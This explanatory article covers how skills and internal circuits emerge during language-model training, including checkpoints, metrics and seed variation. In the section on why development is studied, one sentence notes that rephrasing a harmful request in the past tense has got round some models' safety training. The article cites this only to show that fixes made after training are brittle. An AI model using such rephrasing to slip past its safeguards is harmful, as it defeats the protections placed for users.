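# How Capabilities and Internal Structure Develop During Deep Learning Training

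## What changes inside a network as it trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. In deep learning, a program trains the network by giving the weights random values and then changing them a little at a time so that the network's outputs better fit a set of examples. The network can do nothing useful at first, but after a long training run it may complete sentences, add numbers or write code, even though its wiring stays the same. Researchers who study development in deep learning try to find out when these abilities appear, in what order, and through what internal changes.

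Researchers can observe training unusually closely. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter can record every weight, internal signal and error in a run, and that the equations driving it are known exactly. They argue that training is hard to understand because a vast number of quantities all influence one another.

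### Weights, loss and the training step

According to Simon and colleagues, an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule together specify a training run. The architecture fixes the form of the function $f(x;\theta)$, which takes an input $x$ and all the weights $\theta$. A language model trains on text, usually with the objective of predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given the text "Ada met Priya. Later, Ada met", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the token that actually comes next is "Priya".

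The loss measures how far off the model was. For a single prediction it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If "Priya" got 1%, the loss is 4.6; at 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. Averaging over many predictions gives the training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which gradient descent then lowers by repeating one update:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

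The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. For example, if a network had only one weight $w$ and its loss were $(w-3)^2$, then at $w=0$ the loss would be 9 and the gradient −6. A learning rate of 0.1 would move the weight to 0.6, and the loss would fall to 5.76. A training step does this for all the weights at once, using a small batch of text to estimate the gradient.

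The update rule lowers the average loss and has no separate terms for grammar, names or arithmetic, so a model learns such skills as by-products. The average loss can fall smoothly while the model gains a particular skill suddenly, so a loss curve alone is a poor record of what the model has learned.

A better record requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at single points in training. Pythia, an open family of language models used in many studies of training, comes with 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. This schedule limits how precisely researchers can date a change. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched ten Pythia runs at each of five model sizes for the step at which a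 skill first appears, and had to estimate it as the midpoint between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Those ten runs differ in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews how these choices affect language models. When researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on narrower tasks, the results varied substantially with the seed, and both initial weights and data order contributed. Repeated Pythia-style runs developed in broadly the same way, apart from some identifiable outliers. Studying a single run therefore cannot show whether a finding holds for the training recipe in general or only for that run.

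### Representations, features and circuits

Training directly changes only the network's weights, but researchers are mostly interested in the internal activity those weights produce when the network processes text. The pattern of activity is the network's representation of that text. Because the weights change during training, the same sentence has a different representation at every checkpoint.

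Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. That vector begins the residual stream at the token's position, a running total to which every later layer adds something. Leaving out a rescaling operation, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

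and after the last layer the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

The attention term, $\mathrm{Attn}$, is the sum of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at the positions available to it:

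$$A_{t,t'} = \operatorname{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head sums the values using these weights, transforms the result, and adds it to the residual stream at $t$. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

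A feature is a direction or unit in a representation that stands for one property of the input, such as "this token is a person's name". If the feature is a direction $\phi$, $\phi^\top h$ approximately measures how strongly the feature is present in the activity $h$. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly, since a direction can correlate with a property without being used in the computation.

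A neuron, a single number in the network's activity, often does not correspond to a single feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because such mixed neurons can also arise when a layer has enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

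A circuit is a set of components that together perform an identifiable computation. The sentence about Ada illustrates a small one. At "Priya", one head attends to the previous token and adds to the residual stream the information that this position follows "met". At the final "met", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, has a query that matches this information. It therefore attends to "Priya" and copies that token's identity forward, which raises the probability of "Priya" as the next token. The circuit works for any repeated phrase, and neither head is much use here without the other. An untrained model has both heads, but they do not yet form this circuit. Baherwani and colleagues observed two heads in a Pythia model whose attention was roughly uniform at first. As the model became able to continue a repeated string, one head developed a previous-token pattern and the other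 a copying pattern.

### Three meanings of "emergence"

The best-known use of the word "emergence" compares finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. This emergence with scale concerns the end points of several training runs and, as *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) notes, implies nothing about the models' internal mechanisms. Researchers dispute how many of the reported jumps would still appear under a different scoring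 method.

Abrupt learning, by contrast, happens within one run. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined, the probability of the correct answer stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied with the seed, and larger models made the jump earlier on average. On their string-repetition task, some runs at the smaller sizes never acquired the skill, while all ten runs did at 160 million weights, as did all ten at 410 million. Someone who trained only one model per size could therefore draw an unlucky seed at one size and a lucky one at the next, and report a size threshold that is partly due to chance.

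The remaining meaning of emergence concerns how a whole relates to its parts. When two coins are tossed, seeing one gives no hint about whether they match, but seeing both settles it. Information that is available only from the parts together is called synergy. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergy about outcomes that matter to its task. They explicitly distinguish this part–whole emergence from the definition used by Wei and colleagues.

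Krakauer and colleagues make a related criticism from complexity science. In that field, emergence means that a system can be described in a new, much shorter way that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does for water without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt, and they think plainer words such as "learning" and "compression" cover most of what language-model papers call emergent. Their criterion is closer to part–whole emergence than to the other uses, but it differs because an average over many near-identical parts can be short and predictive without containing anything that a single part lacks.

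Evidence for emergence in one of these meanings is not evidence for the others. A large model might learn addition gradually over its whole run while a small one never learns it, which would be emergence with scale but without abrupt learning. The repetition skill appeared in every run at both 160 and 410 million weights, so it did not emerge with scale between those sizes, no matter how sharply it appeared within each run. The example of the two coins involves neither scale nor training. A jump in behaviour is also weak evidence about how the parts combine. Barez and colleagues report controlled experiments in which behaviour changed sharply even though many attention heads developed gradually and made largely additive contributions.

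### Entropy and mutual information

Part–whole emergence is a claim about amounts of information, so testing it requires a way to measure them. The entropy of a random variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because guessing "heads" is usually right.

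The same entropy formula can measure how widely an attention head spreads its attention. A head that attends evenly to 16 positions has an attention entropy of 4 bits, and one that attends to a single position has an entropy of zero. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task and saw this entropy fall sharply in two heads when the loss dropped.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

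$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Let $X$ be a fair coin flip and $Y$ a noisy copy that matches it 90% of the time. The uncertainty about $X$ is 1 bit before seeing $Y$ and $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits afterwards, so the mutual information between them is 0.53 bits. It drops to 0.19 bits if the copy matches 75% of the time, and to zero if it matches half the time. A copy that is always wrong still carries the full bit, because mutual information measures dependence rather than agreement, and reversing the copy recovers $X$ exactly.

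In a network, $X$ might be a property of the text, such as whether a name has occurred before, and $Y$ the activity of a head. High mutual information then means that someone could infer the property from the head's activity. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not by itself establish a causal mechanism. Later layers might not use the information.

### Why people study development

One reason to study training is to explain finished models. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that most research asks why a trained model produced some output, when the more scientific question is why it developed the behaviour at all. Studying training can also correct conclusions drawn from the finished model alone. Disabling a component in the final model may show that the model now needs it for a skill, but not that the skill first appeared because the component formed. To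 test that, experimenters have to interfere with the component as it forms.

Developers can predict a model's final loss fairly well from its size and computing budget, but individual capabilities are harder to predict. Predicting which training text a model will memorise is among the more advanced cases. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which partly trained checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model would memorise.

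An early forecast gives developers time to act. If a model is starting to memorise private data or pick up a bias, they could change the data mix before the behaviour sets in. Biderman and colleagues contrast this with fixes made after training, which can be brittle. For instance, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round some models' safety training. However, Barez and colleagues warn that if a capability can arrive within a short stretch of training, a clean test result at one checkpoint offers limited assurance about the final model.

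Developmental interpretability, a research programme that Hoogland and colleagues set out in 2023, studies the training process and seeks a mathematical account of its stages. Its best-known tool is the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a solution is. Barez and colleagues describe its main goal as explanation, and distinguish it from "interpretability across time", a related approach whose proponents mainly want to predict and steer what a model learns.

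## Deciding when a capability has appeared

To date a capability, a researcher has to choose which runs and checkpoints to examine, which task to set, how to score it, and what score counts as success. The emergence time is the first checkpoint that reaches that score:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t_k : S(t_k) \ge \tau\,\}$$

Here $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ are the training steps of the saved checkpoints, $S$ is the score and $\tau$ is the threshold. Each of these choices can change $t^*$, and some can make steady progress look like a jump or hide a real jump.

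### Runs and checkpoints

Developers of the most capable commercial models do not publish checkpoints from their training runs. Many other companies let anyone download their models, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) points out that these releases contain only the final product. Research on training therefore relies on a few families of models whose developers also publish intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders cannot directly check whether the findings hold for the most capable commercial models.

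For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same text in the same order. They also released tools for reconstructing every batch, so someone who notices a change between two checkpoints can look up which text the model was trained on in between.

Newer families cover larger models and longer runs. The Allen Institute for AI's first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), has more than 500 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, for models of 1 and 7 billion weights. OLMo 2 went up to 32 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, 20 times as many tokens as Pythia. The *Olmo 3* release (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes all intermediate checkpoints at 7 and 32 billion weights, including those from later stages that concentrate on mathematics, code and long documents. The two 7-billion-weight models in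 *LLM360* (2023) also come with the optimizer's saved state, which is needed to resume training exactly from a checkpoint. The same group later released K2, which *LLM360 K2* (2025) presents as the first fully open model with 65 billion weights.

Even in Pythia, which has 154 checkpoints, most are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens of training. A skill that formed over 50 steps can look the same as one that formed over 900. If two skills first appear at the step-5,000 checkpoint, there is no way to tell which came first. An emergence time between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is uncertain by a factor of two, but one between steps 100,000 and 101,000 by only 1%.

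*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies found induction heads and several other kinds of circuit forming early in the training of Pythia models, between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Unfortunately, that period has only five checkpoints. By contrast, Baherwani and colleagues tested for new skills every ten steps when they trained some models of their own.

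Testing every checkpoint also takes a lot of compute. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to handle ambiguous words, covers nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model at all 154 checkpoints, or 1,386 model copies. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search instead. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, moved to the earlier half if the model had the skill and to the later half if it did not, and repeated. This takes about eight tests per run, but it works only if a model never loses a skill after gaining it. They checked this assumption, and it held for their tasks. The assumption would be risky for general benchmarks, since van der Wal and colleagues saw average accuracy fall between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size they studied below 410 million weights.

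### Tasks and thresholds

A task can show when a skill appears only if some of the models can do the task. On four of the eight benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues used, models of every size up to 410 million parameters did no better than guessing. Ettinger and colleagues had the same problem when they used small models to make decisions about large ones. They pooled the scores of related tasks, devised substitute scores that still separate weak models, and either added questions to the noisiest tasks or dropped those tasks.

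A task may also require something besides the skill it is supposed to measure. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, requires both the knowledge and the habit of answering in the expected format, and that sudden gains come from learning the format. An emergence time measured on MMLU may therefore be when the model learned to answer with a letter.

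The number of test items matters too. Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt to date each skill, because different prompts for the same task showed the skill emerging at different times. If ten prompts each go from failure to success at a different training step, their average rises in ten small jumps and looks gradual. A single prompt avoids this effect but may be unrepresentative, so plotting the individual prompts as well as the average is useful.

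The threshold should be high enough that a model is unlikely to reach it by guessing. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model that guesses will average 25 correct answers, but it has about a 15% chance of getting 30 or more. With a threshold of 30% and 154 checkpoints, one lucky score could set the emergence time long before the model has learned anything. A threshold of 40% is much safer, because a guessing model has less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching it. Requiring several consecutive checkpoints to pass also helps. Some researchers set the threshold relative to the model's final score instead of at a fixed level, which can change the order in which skills appear to emerge.

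### The dispute over metrics

Wei and colleagues published their list of emergent abilities in 2022. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers had scored the tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable improvement.

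Exact-match accuracy is the standard example. It gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a five-token answer entirely right with probability $p^5$:

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

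Suppose three models produce five-token answers and get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, with errors independent across tokens. From each model to the next, per-token accuracy rises by 0.2 and the average number of wrong tokens falls by one. Exact-match accuracy rises by 0.14 and then by 0.42, so the ability appears to emerge suddenly in the third model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family, where accuracy on long answers rose sharply with model size, while token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, improved smoothly.

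Small test sets exaggerate the effect. The first model in the table has a true exact-match accuracy of 3%, but it has a 53% chance of scoring zero on a 20-question test. If it does, the skill will seem absent at that size and present at the next.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general form of the argument. Let $Z_s$ be a continuous score for a model of size $s$. A test that gives credit only above a cut-off $\tau$ reports

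$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

which can shoot up as $Z_s$ drifts past $\tau$. The book's advice is to use a continuous score where possible, to vary the prompts, to remove worked examples from them, and to look for internal quantities that change before the visible jump.

The objection shows that a jump in exact match is not by itself evidence that anything else has jumped. Exact match can still be the right score for a practical purpose when a partly correct answer is useless, as with a door code that has one wrong digit. A continuous score would also jump on some tasks but not on others.

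Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. In an appendix, they rescored three text-generation tasks with every available metric, including several that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Zhao and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues' own count for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, in which 8% of the datasets with pronounced jumps kept them. The scoring rule behind such counts is also open to question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives an example in which four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The rule divides the total gain of 85 points by the median gain from one model to the next, which is 10 points. The result, 8.5, is too low to count as emergent, despite the 70-point jump between the last two models.

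*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of training checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval using two continuous scores, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth). Both stayed near their starting level until the training loss fell below a certain point, and then improved, just as accuracy did. This is good evidence against a pure scoring artefact, but weaker evidence of a sudden gain in knowledge, because learning the multiple-choice format could also raise the probability of the correct letter.

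Baherwani and colleagues avoided multi-token answers and multiple-choice formats. They counted a skill as present when the correct next token was the model's most likely output. This all-or-nothing criterion did not create the jump they saw between neighbouring checkpoints, because the jump was in the token's probability.

Plotting a token's probability, however, could make a steady fall in loss look like a sudden change. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is invisible on a linear scale, although the loss on that token falls from 9.2 to 4.6. A further rise to 0.6 dominates the plot, although the loss falls slightly less, from 4.6 to 0.5. A steady fall in loss would not easily explain a change that happens entirely between two consecutive checkpoints, but plotting the loss on the same token would test this more directly.

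Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics explain only some of the reported cases, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous scores, losses on individual examples and internal representations. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's mechanism.

### Variation between seeds

The dispute over metrics mostly concerned plots with one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small transformers with 200 random seeds at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that could handle the longer numbers and one of runs that mostly could not. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size, while the average rose much more smoothly.

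Suppose, for example, that a run either learns a task and scores 100% or fails and scores 0%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 45%, 55% and 90%. Over many runs, the mean score at each size roughly equals the chance of success, so it rises least between the two middle sizes, by about 10 points. The median scores are 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%, so the median rises by 100 points between those same two sizes.

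An experimenter who trains one model at each size has a 30% chance of seeing the model at the second size fail and the model at the third size succeed. There is a 20% chance of the reverse, in which the larger model appears to have lost a skill that the smaller one had.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure, and still found two clusters, so the clusters are not just another effect of exact match. No run with fewer than three layers could add the longer numbers, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, so chance does not explain everything either. The task does seem to require a minimum model size, but a smaller one than a plot of typical runs would suggest.

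Researchers tested larger language models without training each from scratch by replacing the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then continuing training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, some of the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-weight model scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, while the rest scored 25% or more. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model scored around 25% or higher. This is a less demanding test than 80 complete training runs because most of the starting weights were already trained and were the same in every run.

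Van der Wal and colleagues repeated the whole of training. Their PolyPythias add nine runs to the existing Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Each new run has different initial weights and sees the training text in a different order. Average benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds and improved at about the same stage of training. Only two of the fifty runs were clear outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. Both had sudden spikes in training loss, so anyone averaging results at that size should check how much those two runs contribute.

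Models trained with different seeds reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5, which corresponds to giving the same answer to about 62% of questions if models choose evenly among four options. Benchmark accuracy averages over questions that require different skills, so two runs can have the same score but differ in what they can do.

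That helps to reconcile the stability of the PolyPythias with the large differences found by Baherwani and colleagues, who dated individual skills rather than averaging over benchmarks. Their four tasks were repeating a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Larger models tended to learn all four earlier. Even small models learned to complete the repeated word fairly early, but the task with two people was harder, and models with around 124 million weights failed to learn it on many seeds.

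Zhao and colleagues compared finished runs, while Baherwani and colleagues measured when skills emerged and found that chance affects the timing too. Baherwani and colleagues attribute this variation to the initial weights, but in the PolyPythias the seed also changes the order of the training text, so those runs cannot separate the two effects. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that data order is not the only cause, since benchmark scores of its models with 1.3 billion weights varied substantially between seeds even when the order stayed the same.

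Runs that never learn a skill make it hard to average the time at which the skill appears. Suppose six of ten runs learn it at steps 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000, and the other four have not learned it when training stops at step 143,000. The mean of the six known times is 55,000. If the four failures count as "later than 143,000", the median of all ten is 90,000. The mean leaves out the four failed runs, so it makes the skill look easier to learn than it is. A report of emergence times should at least state how many runs failed.

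The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from ten seeds has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which is far too large to distinguish 45% from 55%. With 200 seeds, the standard error is 3.5 points. Three seeds may not even reveal that there are two clusters, because at a success rate of 50% all three succeed or all three fail a quarter of the time.

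### Jumps that the average loss hides

Averaging over examples can hide a jump even within a single run. For example, a model might learn 100 skills, each of which affects a different 1% of the tokens in a text. If learning one skill suddenly reduces the loss on its tokens from 4 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.03. If the model learns the skills at different times, the average loss curve looks smooth even though each improvement was abrupt.

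In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such jumps without deciding in advance which skills to test. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on each digit of 1,250 answers every 20 steps. They grouped digits whose loss curves had similar shapes. The groups largely matched the digit's place in the answer, such as hundreds or thousands. But the groups did not separate the digits that require carrying a 1 from the previous column. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one.

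One digit can depend on several skills at once, so its loss curve can itself be a sum of separate changes. To pull these apart, Kangaslahti and colleagues developed a method called POLCA, which divides each change in loss among different directions of movement in the space of weights. To a first approximation, the change on example $x$ between two checkpoints is

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

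For each direction $b$, the first factor is how steeply the loss on $x$ changes along it, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved by 0.1, that direction accounts for a fall of 0.2 in the loss on $x$. The full method also corrects for curvature. The method uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, except those along which the average loss did not fall during training.

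Grouping the digits by these separate curves worked much better. In the best group, 97% of the digits involved a carry. The method also gave sensible results for a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, where 22 of the 26 directions left after filtering had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description.

These results show that a smooth loss curve can hide separate episodes of learning, but they are weaker evidence that each episode was abrupt. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most, and call it hidden if that point comes after the overall loss has flattened out. By that definition, 36% of the POLCA groups in the addition experiment had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But every curve bends most somewhere, so a change can meet this definition without being large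 or sudden. A jump along one direction also does not necessarily mean a jump in what the model can do, because changes along other directions may offset it.

The method also needs frequent checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are 50 times further apart than the measurements in the addition experiment, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect wider spacing to leave less information for grouping the curves.

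## The order in which skills appear, and why they come in steps

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 91 small tasks to test whether skills appear in much the same order in every model. Fifty-three of the tasks are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple operations, such as turning "run" into "running" and writing it in capitals.

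The ten models came from the Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each, all from within the first trillion tokens of training. They dated a skill to the first checkpoint at which exact-match accuracy passed 80%, then compared the order of skills between models using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models.

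Copying and answering simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to came early everywhere. Next came changing letters to upper or lower case, then plurals and verb endings, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Harder tasks, including many composite ones, came last or not at all.

Some of the tests have only 12 true-or-false questions, so a model could pass one by guessing. But lucky scores do not explain the agreement. When Liu and colleagues required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row, the average correlation was still 0.79.

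### Fixed and relative thresholds

The agreement depends much more on whether the threshold is a fixed accuracy or a fraction of the model's own best score. Liu and colleagues compared four criteria on the 36 pairs among nine of the models:

| Criterion for emergence | Mean rank correlation | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy, three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
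| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

They explain that a relative threshold can be too easy for a weak model. If a model's best accuracy on a task is 10%, it reaches 80% of that best at 8% accuracy, when it still cannot do the task. They think a fixed threshold more closely marks when the underlying computation starts to work.

Part of the gap may come from tasks that models never learn. Under a fixed threshold, these tasks have no emergence time, and Liu and colleagues tie them all for last place. When two models fail the same tasks, those tasks get the same rank for both models, which raises the correlation. If two models both fail the same 40 of 100 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders, their expected rank correlation is still 0.77. Relative thresholds mostly remove this effect, because a model reaches the required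 fraction of its own best score on almost any task. The high correlations therefore partly reflect that the same tasks are hard for different models. Recalculating them over only the tasks that both models learned would show how similar the order of learning is.

### Do composite skills build on simpler ones?

Liu and colleagues expected each composite task to emerge no earlier than its components, and this held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved giving a first letter. The published example of the simple first-letter task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple task may have been harder than the composites.

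The 54 cases are only modest evidence that models build composite skills out of simpler ones. Ties count as successes, and the checkpoints are often tens of billions of tokens apart. The scoring also favours the expected order. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, it gets both right 72% of the time. It has then passed 80% on the components but not on the composite, even if learning the components did not help it learn the composite. A stronger test would withhold training text that teaches one component and check whether the model learns the composite later.

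### Predicting a learning curve from other tasks

Liu and colleagues also asked whether tasks that a model represents similarly have similar learning curves. They represented each task by a function vector, usually the average activity in one layer at the end of the prompt, taken over prompts the model answered correctly. They then left out one composite task $c$ and predicted its accuracy at each point in training from the accuracies of the other tasks at that same point:

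$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\,a_j(t), \qquad w = (K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_c$$

Here $K$ holds the similarities among the other tasks' vectors, $k_c$ holds their similarities to the vector of the left-out task, and $\lambda$ limits how closely the method fits noise. The weights $w_j$ stay the same throughout training.

Across models, the average squared correlation between predicted and actual curves was between 0.68 and 0.84, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. The error is more informative, because a predicted curve can correlate perfectly with the actual one and still be at the wrong height. When Liu and colleagues predicted the 13-billion-weight model's curves from simple tasks alone, the squared correlation rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error also rose, from 10 to 24 points. Errors grew for every other model too, so the learning curves of composite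 tasks share something that those of simple tasks lack.

This method fills in a learning curve after the fact and does not forecast one, because it needs the other tasks' accuracies at the same checkpoint, and a function vector requires a model that already gets some answers right. Most learning curves also rise during training, so even a poorly chosen mixture of other tasks would correlate somewhat with the missing curve.

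### From word frequency to longer phrases

Researchers can also look for a common order without choosing any skills, by comparing a model's predictions with simple statistics of its training text. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words. The 1-gram probability of a word is its overall frequency, its 2-gram probability depends on the word before it, and its 5-gram probability depends on the four words before it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared these probabilities with the predictions of 1,418 model checkpoints on tens of thousands of words.

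The models' predictions came to resemble 1-gram probabilities first, then 2-gram, and so on up to 5-gram. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, especially in large models. For example, an early checkpoint might give a common word such as "the" a high probability after almost anything, while a later one might give "York" a high probability specifically after "New".

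Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each model's log-probabilities from three quantities at once: word frequency, 5-gram probability, and how similar a word's meaning is to that of its context. They found three phases. The influence of word frequency first rises sharply, then falls while that of 5-grams rises, and finally the changes slow down. Together, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities when word frequency had its greatest influence, and at least half later on. This close fit does not mean that the models contain tables of n-grams, since a different computation could produce similar probabilities.

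The same phases appeared in transformers, in Mamba (a state-space model) and in RWKV (a recurrent network). Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may matter more than the architecture, although their Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later.

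### How the order can be stable when the timing is not

These results and the large differences between seeds that Baherwani and colleagues found can both be true. A skill's emergence time can vary a lot between seeds without changing the overall order, as long as the typical times of different skills are even further apart. Suppose copying usually emerges after 5 billion tokens and three-step arithmetic after 500 billion. Doubling or halving either time would not reverse their order. With the same variation, two skills that usually emerge at 50 and 60 billion tokens would often swap places.

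A rank correlation over about 100 tasks mostly reflects pairs of tasks that emerge far apart in training. If emergence times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two models with a rank correlation of 0.81 still learn roughly one in five pairs of tasks in opposite orders.

The design of the two studies also hides some of the variation. Liu and colleagues had only one run of each model. Their twenty checkpoints per Pythia run are about 7,000 steps apart, so smaller shifts in timing may not show up. They also left out models below 410 million weights because these did poorly, but these are the models in which the seed most often determines whether a skill appears. Michaelov and colleagues did compare seeds and found almost identical curves, but each curve averages over tens of thousands of words, so differences on particular words can cancel out. Predicting that translation will follow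 copying is therefore much safer than predicting the step at which either will appear.

Deliberately changing the starting weights can also change when skills appear. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on formal logic before training it on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, it reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random weights. The size of this head start is uncertain because the comparison model ended at 77.3%, so it seems to have reached 80% and then fallen. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one model with such preliminary training reached 80%, which biases the comparison towards preliminary training.

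### Steps in a two-layer linear network

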